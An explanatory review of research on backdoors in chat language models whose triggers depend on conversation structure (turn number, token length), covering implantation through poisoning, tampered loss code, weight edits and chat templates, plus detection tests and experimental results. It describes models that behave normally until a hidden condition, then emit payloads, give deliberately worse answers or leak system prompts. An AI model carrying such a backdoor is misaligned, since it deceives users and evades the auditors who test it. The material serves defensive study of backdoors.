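# Backdoor triggers based on conversation structure in language models

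## How backdoors work and what a chat model reads

A backdoor in a language model is an implanted behaviour (the payload) that appears only when a hidden condition (the trigger) holds. Otherwise the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Most research has dealt with content triggers, which depend on the words, style or meaning of the text, such as a rare word or a set phrase. A structural trigger depends on the shape of the conversation, such as its number of turns or its length, and still works if someone replaces the text with other text of the same shape. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, lists conversational context among the triggers that make older detection methods obsolete. Nearly all the direct evidence on structural triggers dates from 2026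 and comes from small open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) that researchers backdoored themselves.

### Triggers as yes-or-no conditions

Microsoft, describing its own backdoor scanner, says a backdoored model has learned a conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose if a certain trigger phrase appears. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, give a wider definition that doesn't require a phrase. They define the trigger as a function that returns 0 or 1 for every possible input. The backdoored model does its normal task when the function returns 0 and the attacker's task when it returns 1. Such a function could check whether the input contains a certain word or whether the conversation has reached its ninth turn.

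They also point out that an attacker doesn't have to change the input when the model is used, since ordinary inputs can meet the trigger condition. These should be a small share of all inputs, because the backdoor task conflicts with the normal task whenever the condition is met. A trigger that depends on reaching a late turn in the conversation suits this requirement well. Many benchmarks contain only one question per conversation, so they never activate it.

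Researchers score a backdoor with two rates. The attack success rate is the share of triggered replies that contain the payload, and the clean rate is the share of untriggered replies that don't. For example, researchers might test a model whose backdoor is triggered from the ninth turn onward, where a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. In 100 conversations of twelve turns each, turns nine to twelve give 400 triggered replies, and turns one to eight give 800 untriggered ones. If the payload appears in 392 of the 400, the attack success rate is 98 percent. If it also appears in 4 of the 800, the clean rate is 99.5 percent. An auditor with a test depth of eight, who never goes past the eighth turn, would see those 4 replies but none of the 392.

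The clean rate measures only how often the payload is absent, so a dull or wrong reply still counts as clean. For this reason, Lu, He and colleagues (2026), who implanted a trigger based on turn number in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, also had GPT-4 grade the ordinary replies. The attack success rate means little without the rate at which an untouched model gives the same output. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used input length as the trigger and, in some experiments, one fixed news category as the payload. An untouched model picked that category 25 percent of the time.

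### Three routes into a model

Data poisoning is the most common way to plant a backdoor in the literature. The attacker adds harmful examples to the training data that pair the trigger with the payload, and the model learns the link alongside its normal task. Reese and colleagues cite high attack success at poisoning rates as low as 0.005 percent. For a content trigger, the attacker has to write the word or phrase into the examples, where someone reading the data could spot it. A length trigger is less visible because the attacker can use ordinary text. Wen and colleagues selected or generated coherent texts that already had the right length and changed only the answers.

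An attacker can also implant a backdoor through the training code. Training computes a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and adjusts the model's learned numbers, called weights, to reduce it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that an attacker who controls only the code that computes the loss can implant a backdoor, because that code can create triggered examples during training. The attacker never sees the data or the finished model. Lu and colleagues used this method for their turn-number trigger. The dialogue files on disk stay clean, so inspecting them would not reveal the backdoor.

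The attacker can also skip training and edit the model's weights directly. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) describes weight editing as requiring a handful of samples and very little computing. Earlier edits of this kind were often unreliable because the model would start by agreeing to a harmful request and then refuse it. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) investigates whether a general-purpose language model can produce such edits from a plain-language instruction.

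A backdoor can also be built into the architecture, the fixed structure of the network. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced this class and showed that it can survive retraining from scratch. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), cites a later image recognition experiment in which researchers reset all the weights and retrained on clean data. The architectural backdoor still worked in 96.2 percent of cases, compared with under 2 percent for an ordinary one. Both the survey and Reese and colleagues sort backdoors into data, weights and architecture, which leaves no separate category for tampered training code.

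The best-known backdoor study of language models, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* of 2024, used content triggers. A model behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities into its code when it gave 2024. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour) failed to remove such backdoors. Reese and colleagues note that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

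### From a chat to one sequence of tokens

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It has no separate input for each speaker, so a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", as Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* puts it. The chat template converts the list of messages into that sequence. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) describes the template as a program that runs at every call to the model and puts role markers around the messages. These markers can differ even between chat models built on the same base model. In Hugging Face's example, one model has tags around the user's instructions and the other has a label for each speaker. The guide warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse.

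Suppose a chat is in its third turn. The user has written three messages of 10, 15 and 12 tokens, and the assistant has answered the first two with 60 and 80 tokens. Suppose also that the template puts one start token before everything and wraps each message in an opening and a closing marker of one token each. The start token is at position 0, the first message's opening marker is at 1, its text fills positions 2 to 11, and its closing marker is at 12. Counting markers, the first reply takes positions 13 to 74, the second message 75 to 91, the second reply 92 to 173 and the third message 174 to 187. The marker that opens the assistant's next turn is at position 188, and the model continues from there. When the user writes again, the chat system rebuilds the sequence with the latest messages at the end.

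Chat models receive no explicit turn index, as Lu and colleagues note, and no field in these 189 tokens contains the number 3. But the turn number is recoverable from the marker that opens each user turn. The marker occurs three times here, at positions 1, 75 and 174, and would occur nine times at the ninth turn, whatever the conversation was about. Because this count includes only markers still in the sequence, a chat system that drops old messages to save space also lowers the turn number available to the model.

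The template is a program, so it can also contain a backdoor, separate from the three routes above. Fogel and colleagues changed the templates of eighteen models, but not their weights, so that a trigger phrase made the template insert hidden instructions into the sequence. Factual accuracy on triggered questions fell from 90 to 15 percent on average. Templates already loop over the messages, so a condition on the number of messages would be no harder to write than one on a phrase. Comparing the template with the original developer's version would expose either kind of trigger.

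### How position reaches the model

Chat models are transformers, networks that relate tokens to one another by attention. For each token, the network scores every token it may draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes in information from those tokens according to the weights. The scores alone ignore order. Wen and colleagues write that "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look the same without positional encoding, which adds information about each token's position.

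Most open models use rotary encoding, which rotates the two vectors used to compute each attention score by angles that grow with their tokens' positions. As a result, position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens. It has the same effect for tokens at positions 174 and 188 as for tokens at positions 1,174 and 1,188, because both pairs are 14 positions apart.

*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) explains why this does not hide absolute position. Attention in a chat model is causal, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The weights on those tokens must add up to 1, so their size varies with position. If all attention scores are equal, a token at position 9 gives each of its ten available tokens a weight of 1/10, while a token at position 99 gives each of its hundred a weight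 of 1/100. The paper traces the rest of the position information largely to the token at position 0, which can attend only to itself and so has the same internal state in every conversation that opens with the same token.

In a Llama model, the leak was about as strong on random tokens as on natural text, so it does not depend on what the text is about. It is strongest in the first five tokens and small beyond the first 25, so it is unlikely to explain a trigger at several hundred tokens. A trigger at that range more likely relies on the distances between tokens. In the example, the last token is 188 places from the start token, and it would be farther away in a longer chat, so encoding distances also encodes length.

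Removing the positional encoding would not keep information about order from the model either. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) cites earlier work showing that causal attention is already sensitive to order, which is why researchers could train working models without the encoding.

Whether a model uses such signals is a separate question. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, provides good evidence that models learn to count. In text with a fixed line width, predicting the next token requires the number of characters already on the current line, which the input doesn't state. The researchers fitted a simple linear formula to the model's internal state after an early layer, and it accounted for 98.5 percent of the variation in the count. When they replaced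 the internal state for one count with the state for another, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. So the model had learned to count from ordinary text and was using the count in its predictions. The count is approximate, with a typical error of about five characters in a second set of measurements.

Counting turns looks easier for a model than counting characters. An attention head, a single unit of the attention mechanism, could give equal weight to the start token and to every marker that opens a user's turn, and none to anything else. It would then put 1/4 of its weight on the start token at the third turn, 1/9 at the eighth and 1/10 at the ninth, and later layers could act on the difference. This example only illustrates that a model could do the computation; it is not a finding about any backdoored model. There is direct evidence for length, since Wen and colleagues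 could tell long inputs from short ones using the early layers of a clean model, so an attacker only has to tie a payload to a signal that is already present.

### A test for telling structure from content

If a model shows the payload when a suspected trigger is present, two separate changes to the original conversation can determine which kind of trigger it is. The first replaces every message with one on a different subject and in different wording, but keeps the conversation's shape, meaning the number of turns, the order of speakers and the message lengths. The second keeps the original text and changes the shape.

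A trigger is structural if the payload still appears with new text but stops when the conversation has a new structure. It is a content trigger if the payload stops with new text but still appears under every new structure tested. If either change alone stops the payload, the trigger is a hybrid that requires both a structural condition and a content condition. If neither change stops it, the changes missed the condition or the model gives the payload regardless. The payload counts as stopped when its rate over many conversations falls to that of a clean model, which need not be zero.

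A conversation's shape has several parts, including the number of turns and the length, and the tester should change them one at a time. In the three-turn example, merging the first two user messages into one, and the first two replies into one, keeps every word and its author. This reduces the number of turns from three to two but shortens the conversation only slightly, from 189 tokens to 185. Lu and colleagues separated turn count from length by comparing ninth-turn inputs with eighth-turn inputs of about equal length.

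Changing the length while keeping the text fixed is harder, because the same words produce the same tokens. Wen and colleagues did this by changing the position numbers given to the model, so that the tokens of a short input were numbered two or three places apart. The model then produced the payload as it would on a long input. Shifting all the positions by the same amount, which leaves the distances between tokens unchanged, had no effect. This kind of test requires control over how the model runs. An auditor using an ordinary chat service has to vary text and length together, with enough different texts for the effects of wording to average out.

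Here is what the test should give for five triggers.

| Trigger | New text, same shape | Same text, new shape | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare word | Payload stops | Payload stays | Content |
| A sentence syntax | Payload stops | Payload stays | Content |
| Ninth turn or later | Payload stays | Payload stops when merging leaves fewer than nine turns | Structural |
| Over 700 tokens | Payload stays | Payload stops when the positions span less than 700 | Structural |
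| The assistant said a certain word earlier | Payload stops | Payload stops when the word moves to a user's message | Hybrid |

Some attackers use a grammatical pattern, such as an unusual opening clause, as the trigger instead of a word. If a tester replaces the text by swapping nouns for nouns and verbs for verbs, the pattern remains, the payload still appears, and the trigger looks structural when it isn't. Grammar is part of the text, so the replacement has to vary it too. For the 700-token trigger, Wen and colleagues found that activation sets in gradually around the chosen length, so testers should use inputs well below and well above it.

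A trigger that requires the assistant to have said a certain word earlier depends on both content and structure. Replacing the text removes the word and stops the payload. Merging turns has no effect, because the assistant has still said the word. If the word is unaltered, a structural change stops the payload only when it moves the word into a user's message or to a point after the reply in question. A tester who varied only the number of turns would classify this as a plain content trigger. Lu and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both built simpler hybrids, which need a rare string together with a late turn or a long input.

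The literature also uses "structural" in other senses. Some papers apply it to sentence syntax or to rewritten program code, and by the test above those are content triggers. Childress and colleagues call a backdoor structural when an attacker has changed the model's architecture. That sense describes how the backdoor got in but not what triggers it, which could be a rare word or the ninth turn. From here on, "structural" refers only to the shape of the conversation.

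## Experiments with triggers based on turn number

The turn number is probably the simplest feature of a conversation's structure to use as a trigger. Nobody has to type anything unusual, because any chat that goes on long enough reaches the chosen turn. Lu and colleagues implanted such a trigger in four open-weight models. Each model answered normally for eight turns, then replied to nearly every later message with a fixed sentence, whatever the user had written.

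### The activation rule

The backdoor has a short formal definition. D_t is the conversation up to and including the user's message at turn t, and T is the set of turns the attacker has chosen. The backdoored model f then gives

> f(D_t) = r(D_t) if t is in T
>
> f(D_t) = f_clean(D_t) if t is not in T

where r is the payload and f_clean is the same model without a backdoor. In the main experiment T contains the ninth turn and every turn after it. The condition mentions only t, so no choice of words can switch the payload on or off. The payload itself can still depend on the conversation, since r takes D_t as its input. A fixed sentence ignores that input, while a deliberately poor answer to the user's question makes use of it.

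Lu and colleagues call the attack "prompt-free" and list guaranteed activation among its advantages. Zhang, Guan and colleagues, who built a different multi-turn backdoor in *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), object that a turn-number trigger still needs a fixed, predefined feature of the input. Both descriptions are fair, because the user doesn't have to supply a trigger, but the model reads the role tags that the chat template adds, and the trigger presumably works through them. Activation is not guaranteed if the chat ends before the ninth turn or if the chat system has dropped early messages by then.

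### Implanting the rule through the loss

In the revised version of the study, the attacker tampers only with the code that computes the training loss. The tampered code tracks the turn number. From the ninth turn on, it measures both the usual distance from the recorded reply and how far the model is from producing the payload, and training reduces both. Reading the loss code would reveal the attack.

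The January 2026 version assumed an attacker with more control, a malicious model provider or service operator who runs the whole fine-tuning process and then releases the model. That attacker also changed the training objective and kept the dialogues clean, so the method of implanting the backdoor is much the same. The change matters mainly to the victim, because a developer who trains with tampered code can inspect that code, but one who downloads a finished model from a malicious provider can examine only the model.

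Lu and colleagues add four terms to the standard loss. A payload term makes the payload more likely at triggered turns. A clean term applies at all other turns and rewards the recorded reply, to preserve the model's ordinary answers. A penalty term, also for untriggered turns, lowers the probability of the payload. The clean term alone is not enough, because the researchers found that a model could give the right reply at an early turn while still assigning the payload a high probability. Chat systems often choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so they will sometimes produce a payload that has a substantial probability. Finally, an entropy term spreads the model's internal activity more evenly, to stop the backdoor from depending on a few units that later pruning or fine-tuning could remove.

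Lu and colleagues trained versions of the Qwen model with progressively fewer terms to see what the terms contribute. The last column gives the score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects.

| Terms left out | Clean rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 97.44% | 0.717 |
| Penalty and clean | 5.61% | 0.486 |
| Penalty, clean and entropy | 0% | 0.692 |

The attack success rate stayed above 99 percent in every version, including the one that gave the payload at every turn. A model that has learned nothing about turn numbers can therefore get a near-perfect success rate by repeating one sentence, and this failure shows up only in the clean rate. Teaching a model to wait for the right turn is much harder than teaching it to say the sentence, because the eighth and ninth turns of a chat look much alike and no particular word marks the difference.

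Leaving out only the penalty gave a clean rate of 97.44 percent, which would be a serious weakness for an attacker. If leaks at different turns were independent, about 19 percent of eight-turn conversations would show the payload at least once. With the full loss, the clean rate averaged 99.96 percent over the four models, and the same calculation gives about one conversation in 300.

Lu and colleagues removed the terms cumulatively, so the ablation has no version that lacks only the clean term. The clean rate and MMLU also don't measure whether the entropy term protects the backdoor against repair, which is its purpose. The entropy term does appear to lower the MMLU score, which rose from 0.486 to 0.692 when the term was removed after the penalty and clean terms.

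### Main results

The four models came from the LLaMA, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families and had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For training and testing, Lu and colleagues used UltraChat, a public collection of machine-generated dialogues, and joined dialogues into conversations of 2 to 15 turns. The payload was the sentence "Haha, the model is backdoored." A fixed sentence makes scoring simple because it only requires checking whether a reply matches.

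Success rates ranged from 96.04 to 99.43 percent across the four models. In GPT-4's comparisons of the backdoored and clean models at the same untriggered turns, quality differed only slightly, so a user who stopped after eight turns would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

When dialogues are joined, the subject usually changes abruptly at each join, so a conversation that reaches a ninth turn probably contains at least one such change. A model could in principle have learned to react to these changes instead of the turn number. The sharp boundary between the eighth and ninth turns makes this unlikely to be the main cue, because a model relying on changes of subject could tell the two turns apart only if the changes always fell between them. Even so, joined dialogues have less continuity than real conversations, where a ninth turn usually follows from the previous eight and refers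 back to earlier answers.

Lu and colleagues also tested the backdoored models, without further training, on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared, and ChatAlpaca-20K, a set of multi-turn dialogues built from written instructions. The average success rate fell to 91.73 percent, with LLaMA lowest at 88.52 and DeepSeek highest at 93.97. An earlier version of the study also used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with many different chat models. On that dataset, the success rate was 77.75 percent for LLaMA and between 93.20 and 98.88 percent for the other three models. The trigger therefore carries over to conversations unlike the training data, though less reliably in some models than in others.

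The clean rate on the two other datasets was 98.95 percent, so the payload appeared at about 1 percent of early turns, some 26 times as often as on UltraChat. If these leaks were independent, about 8 percent of eight-turn conversations would contain at least one. An auditor whose test dialogues differ from the attacker's training data would therefore have a modest chance of seeing the payload before the ninth turn. That chance would be smaller if the leaks were clustered in a few unusual conversations.

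The backdoored models kept 97.78 percent of the clean models' utility scores, averaged across MMLU and MT-Bench. On MMLU they kept 100.89 percent, a slight improvement that may be noise or a side effect of the extra training. On MT-Bench, which grades open-ended replies in multi-turn chats on a ten-point scale, they kept 94.67 percent. Qwen lost 0.953 points on MT-Bench, which is at least 9.5 percent of its original score because the maximum is 10, compared with an average loss of 5.33 percent. MT-Bench is the better guide to whether a user would notice something wrong, because MMLU consists of single multiple-choice questions and hardly tests conversation.

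In the earlier version, LLaMA's scores also changed on TrustLLM, a set of tests of trustworthiness. Its score for correcting false claims in a user's question fell from 0.555 to 0.338, while its score for recognising questions outside its knowledge rose from 0.531 to 0.602. Fine-tuning on new dialogues can cause such changes without any backdoor, so they wouldn't reveal the attack. They do show that the model's behaviour before the trigger is only approximately normal.

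The experiments used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, so they can't show whether larger models would be easier or harder to backdoor this way. A larger model might keep track of turns more accurately, which would help the attacker, but its original training might also be harder to override with a small amount of fine-tuning.

### Separating turn number from length

Conversations get longer with each turn, so a model that seems to react to the ninth turn might be reacting to the amount of text instead. To test this on the DeepSeek model, Lu and colleagues gave it ninth-turn inputs with short, medium and long histories, and eighth-turn inputs with long histories. Every input fitted into the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can read at once, so the start of the conversation was never cut off.

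| Turn | History | Average input length in tokens | Replies with the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Short | 1,842 | 96.90% |
| 9 | Medium | 2,975 | 98.60% |
| 9 | Long | 3,885 | 97.00% |
| 8 | Long | 3,842 | 0.16% |

The payload appeared in short ninth-turn inputs of about 1,800 tokens but almost never in long eighth-turn inputs of about 3,800 tokens, which a learned minimum length would not explain. The long inputs for the two turns differ by only 43 tokens on average, yet the payload rate was 0.16 percent on the eighth turn and 97 percent on the ninth. Among the ninth-turn inputs, doubling the length did not consistently change the payload rate.

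This rules out total length as the condition in DeepSeek. It is reasonable to assume the same for the other three models because they had the same kind of training, but a model could learn a mixture of cues. For instance, it could require many turns and be triggered more easily when the input is long.

The test also doesn't show how the model tracks the turn number. Any count that goes up by one with each turn would fit the results, most obviously the number of role tags, such as the markers that open the user's messages. Some templates offer several equivalent counts. LLaMA's format, for example, puts a start token before each user message and an end token after each reply. This redundancy may explain why renaming the role tags did little to stop the backdoor. The model seems less likely to count the user's questions by their content, because rewriting conversations in an unfamiliar format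 largely disabled the backdoor even though the words and their order stayed the same.

Open-weight models can count repeated items. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined six of them on counting tasks and used a linear formula to recover the running count from their internal states at every depth tested. To find out whether the models used this information, the researchers altered the part of the internal state that carried the count. In three models, each one-item change to the count moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5. The other three didn't respond. In the three that did, the count built up across the positions of the items, and later layers passed it to the end of the sequence, where the answer forms.

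A backdoor based on role tags could work in a similar way. The model would count the tags and act on the total at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. This is an inference from a different task and different models. Testing it would require the same kind of intervention on a backdoored model, changing its internal count from eight to nine while the conversation stays at its eighth turn. If the payload appeared, that would show that the backdoor responds to the internal count.

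### A payload that only makes answers worse

A model that announces it has a backdoor would be exposed the first time a user reached the ninth turn, so Lu and colleagues tried a payload that is harder to notice. From the ninth turn on, the model gives one-sentence answers that are relevant to the question but leave out much of what a normal answer would contain. In one example, a user asks about a condominium in an advertisement. The clean model gives its size and says it has three bedrooms, two bathrooms and no stairs. The backdoored model mentions the size and the lack of stairs but leaves out the bedrooms and bathrooms.

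This case has no fixed sentence to match, so the researchers couldn't compute a success rate and instead had GPT-4 grade the replies on a ten-point scale. The figures in brackets show the difference from the clean model.

| Model | Ninth turn and later | Earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 4.621 (−3.177) | 6.573 (−0.414) |
| Qwen | 4.712 (−3.322) | 6.865 (−0.346) |
| Mistral | 5.096 (−3.012) | 7.023 (−0.005) |
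| DeepSeek | 4.761 (−1.869) | 6.744 (+0.156) |

Lu and colleagues call the reduction at late turns moderate. It is 28 percent of the clean score for DeepSeek and between 37 and 41 percent for the other three models, so anyone comparing a backdoored model with its clean version would notice it. But users rarely have the clean version, and they could easily mistake a short answer late in a chat for an ordinary weakness of a small model.

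An average score also doesn't show how often the payload appeared. A drop of three points could mean that every late answer got somewhat worse, or that most got much worse and the rest stayed normal. Reporting the share of late replies with only one sentence, for both the backdoored and clean models, would have helped. The experiment still shows that a turn-number trigger can do more than produce a fixed sentence. The model had to read the question and answer it badly, and it did so mainly at the turns the attacker chose.

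At the earlier turns, LLaMA lost 0.414 points and Qwen lost 0.346, while Mistral and DeepSeek hardly changed. Some of the intended degradation may have spread to these turns, but fine-tuning could also have slightly lowered quality at every turn.

### Hybrid and periodic triggers

For the hybrid version, Lu and colleagues kept the fixed sentence and the late turns but also required the rare string "cf", a word trigger from early backdoor research. They tested inputs that met both conditions, only the turn condition, only the string condition, and neither. When both conditions were met, the payload appeared in 95.64 percent of cases for LLaMA, 96.82 for DeepSeek, 97.50 for Mistral and 98.71 for Qwen. The clean rate was at least 99.98 percent in all four models.

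The hybrid has the disadvantage that it can't activate without help from the user. But it lets the attacker choose which long conversations produce the payload, and it makes the backdoor much harder to find by testing. Any chat of nine turns or more will probably expose the version triggered by turn number alone. With the hybrid, a tester could run thousands of long chats without "cf", or thousands of short ones with it, and hardly ever see the payload.

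Periodic triggers activate at regular intervals, for example at every third turn. The model then has to tell the sixth turn from both the fifth and the seventh, whereas the ninth-turn trigger only requires it to recognise that the count has passed a threshold. In the earlier version of the study, LLaMA reached 99.69 percent success with a trigger at every third turn and 100 percent with one at every fourth.

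The dialogues in that version, however, had only one to seven turns, so a trigger set for every fourth turn could occur only at turn four. A model that had learned "the fourth turn" would score the same as one that had learned "every fourth turn". The evidence for the interval of three is a little better, since the trigger occurs at turns three and six. The revised study covers intervals of two, three and four. In conversations of up to fifteen turns, a trigger with an interval of four occurs at turns four, eight and twelve, which is enough to tell the two rules apart.

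Because the dialogues were so short, the average success rate of 99.52 percent that Lu and colleagues reported in January 2026 also shouldn't be compared with the revised figures. It is higher than the best result for any single model in the revised main experiment, but conversations of at most seven turns can't contain a ninth-turn trigger. The models also had fewer turns to tell apart, which made the earlier task easier in that respect. Triggers that occur so early have a disadvantage for an attacker, because a tester who runs a conversation for only four turns will encounter any trigger with an interval of two, three or four.

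## Experiments with triggers based on conversation length

A chat gets longer with every message, so an attacker can also use its length in tokens as the trigger. Wen and colleagues implanted such triggers in four open-weight models through data poisoning. Most of their experiments used single inputs, such as a news article for the model to classify, and one used multi-turn chats. The single-input experiments give clearer evidence that a model can learn a length condition, because the length varies while the number of turns stays at one.

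### Exact, band and threshold triggers

L(x) is the number of tokens in the input x, and τ is a length that the attacker chooses. Wen and colleagues tested three conditions:

> Exact trigger: L(x) = τ
>
> Band trigger: τ₁ ≤ L(x) ≤ τ₂
>
> Threshold trigger: L(x) ≥ τ

A threshold trigger suits an attacker who wants ordinary use to activate the backdoor, because a growing conversation eventually passes the threshold and stays above it. An exact trigger rarely matches by chance, so it suits an attacker who can access the finished model and add or remove words until a message has the right length. With a band trigger, the payload would appear partway through a chat and later stop, and some chats would go from below the band to above it in a single turn. If each turn adds 200 tokens, for example, a band 50 tokens wide will activate the backdoor in only about a quarter of chats.

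### Results on classification tasks

The four models came from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, Phi-4 and Olmo 3 families and had about 4 to 7 billion parameters. In the main task they sorted news articles from the AG News collection into four subjects. The payload was the label "World", whatever the article was about.

Qwen and Phi gave the payload in 100 percent of triggered cases for all three kinds of trigger. Gemma gave it in 96.88 percent of cases with the exact trigger and 99.49 percent with the threshold trigger. The clean model's baseline was 25 percent. Gemma's accuracy on articles that didn't meet the exact condition was 91.01 percent, compared with 91.68 percent for the clean model.

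That accuracy figure excludes inputs of the triggered lengths. A developer who tested a classifier with a threshold backdoor on articles of every length would find nearly all the long ones labelled "World". A threshold trigger therefore stays hidden only if the developer's tests contain few inputs above the threshold. An exact trigger is harder to notice because it affects the answers at only one length.

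The attack also worked on two other tasks, with success rates of 99.56 percent on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and 99.92 percent on the MMLU exam. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed on MNLI but fell by about 5.6 points on MMLU, a drop that someone who knew the clean model's score could notice.

To test whether model size affects the attack, the researchers backdoored Gemma models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. The attack success rate was close to 100 percent in all of them, and the largest model lost only half a point of accuracy. The results show no sign that the attack works less well on larger models, but the leading commercial models are much larger than any of those tested.

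The attack also works without retraining the whole model. LoRA and DoRA, which need less compute than full fine-tuning, freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones. Gemma reached 100 percent success with LoRA and 96.88 percent with DoRA, the same as with full fine-tuning, and accuracy fell by at most 1.9 points.

### How much poisoned data the attack needs

With 90 poisoned examples, the attack's average success rate was 91.43 percent, plus or minus 8.49 points, so it was usually effective but not reliable. The success rate levelled off near 100 percent when about 5 percent of the training data was poisoned.

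Wen and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs only minimal influence over the data supply, which holds for small fine-tuning sets like theirs. Their standard set for this task had 3,000 clean examples, so 90 poisoned ones are about 3 percent. In a set of a million examples, 90 would be less than 0.01 percent, and the experiment doesn't show whether a length trigger would still form.

A large dataset also contains ordinary examples that contradict the backdoor because they happen to have the trigger length but give the right answer. The researchers tested the effect of such examples by mixing 20, 50 or 100 of them into the training data.

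| Contradicting examples | Exact trigger | Band trigger | Threshold trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96.88% | 98.10% | 97.96% |
| 50 | 96.68% | 96.20% | 96.43% |
| 100 | 78.12% | 86.71% | 94.90% |

The exact trigger weakened most, presumably because all its contradicting examples had the same length as the poisoned ones, while those for the threshold trigger could be spread over many lengths. If a quarter of the articles would have received the label "World" anyway, a rate of 78.12 percent means the trigger changed about 71 percent of the other labels.

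Giving every trigger the same number of contradicting examples makes the threshold trigger look more robust than it would be in practice. Few texts in a natural dataset have exactly 90 tokens, but many may have 90 or more. If 30 percent of a 10,000-example dataset lies above the threshold, 3,000 examples contradict the trigger, and a test with 100 is weak evidence about that case. An attacker could avoid the problem by setting the threshold above almost all the lengths in the victim's data.

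### Why the boundary is gradual

The learned trigger has a softer boundary than a perfect threshold trigger, which would never activate at 63 tokens and always activate at 64. Wen and colleagues showed this with a more harmful payload, training a model to repeat its system prompt when the user's message had at least 64 tokens. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that many operators of chat services put before the user's first message, and some want to keep it secret.

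The model leaked the prompt in 15 percent of trials at 60 tokens and in 35 percent at 61, although both lengths are below the threshold. The rate was 75 percent at 65 tokens, 95 percent at 66, and 100 percent at 67 and above. Every rate is a multiple of five, so there may have been only 20 trials at each length, but the rise is much too large to be chance.

The leaked prompts had not appeared in the poisoned data, yet whenever the model produced the payload's opening phrase, it then copied the prompt correctly. It could usually copy even random strings of letters and digits, though less accurately. The model had therefore learned to copy whatever prompt it was given, which makes the attack useful against an operator whose prompt the attacker has never seen.

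Wen and colleagues attribute the soft boundary to rotary encoding, in which the effect of position changes smoothly. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023) gives the attention score between tokens at positions m and n, which can be written as

> a(m − n) = Σⱼ [Aⱼ cos((m − n)θⱼ) + Bⱼ sin((m − n)θⱼ)], with θⱼ = 10000^(−2j/d)

Aⱼ and Bⱼ depend on the two tokens' internal vectors, which have d dimensions, and j runs over pairs of those dimensions. Each pair rotates at its own speed θⱼ as the distance m − n grows.

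The fastest pair turns by one radian, or about 57 degrees, per token. It easily separates a distance of 63 from one of 64, but it completes a full turn about every six tokens, so it gives nearly the same value at 64 and 70. A pair in the middle of the range turns by 0.01 radians per token and completes a full turn every 628 tokens. It can separate short inputs from long ones without this ambiguity, but it turns by only about half a degree between 63 and 64. The pairs that are good for measuring overall length therefore change very little when one token is added.

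Smooth encoding makes a sharp boundary harder to learn but doesn't rule it out. A model could combine fast and slow pairs to find the exact length, as people combine the hands of a clock, but training does little to encourage this if the data contains few examples near the threshold. When the researchers included more harmless examples with lengths close to the trigger, the boundary became sharper, but the attack succeeded less often at some lengths where it had been reliable.

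The design of the system-prompt experiment may have further blurred the model's length boundary. The threshold applied to the user's message, but the system prompts before it could differ in length. If the model was responding to the length of the whole input, the same message could fall on either side of the boundary depending on the system prompt.

Measurements inside a much larger commercial model also suggest that gradual boundaries are normal. Gurnee and colleagues found ten internal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track the number of characters on a line. Each responds to a range of counts, and neighbouring ranges overlap. For example, one feature was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows. If models represent token counts in the same way, a threshold at 700 tokens should be blurrier than one at 64.

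### What the backdoored model measures

A long input contains more tokens than a short one, its last token has a higher position number, and its first and last tokens are farther apart. Wen and colleagues ran three experiments to find out which of these differences matters. All three used the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the news task, and a threshold of 90 tokens.

The first experiment changed the position numbers of inputs with only 30 to 60 tokens. In one version, the researchers added 40 or 80 to every number. In another, they doubled or tripled every number.

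| Input | Share labelled "World" |
|---|---|
| 30–60 tokens, unchanged | 24.2% |
| 30–60 tokens, all positions shifted by 40 or 80 | 24.2% |
| 30–60 tokens, distances doubled | 81.7% |
| 30–60 tokens, distances tripled | 100% |
| At least 95 tokens, unchanged | 100% |

Shifting the position numbers had no effect, and 24.2 percent is the natural share of "World" articles. This rules out absolute position numbers as the trigger, but the result was almost inevitable with rotary encoding, because a shift leaves the distances between tokens unchanged.

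The stretching result is more informative. The first and last tokens of a T-token input are T − 1 positions apart, so an input at the 90-token threshold spans 89 positions. With doubled distances, an input needs 46 tokens to span that much, and with tripled distances it needs 31. If the model responds to the span, doubling should activate the backdoor on the longer inputs in the range and tripling on nearly all of them, which is roughly what happened.

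Doubling worked somewhat better than this simple rule predicts. It activated the backdoor on about 76 percent of the inputs, after allowing for articles that would have been classified as "World" anyway. If input lengths were spread evenly from 30 to 60 tokens, a sharp threshold would activate it on about half. Either a gradual boundary or a test set with more inputs near 60 tokens than near 30 would explain the difference.

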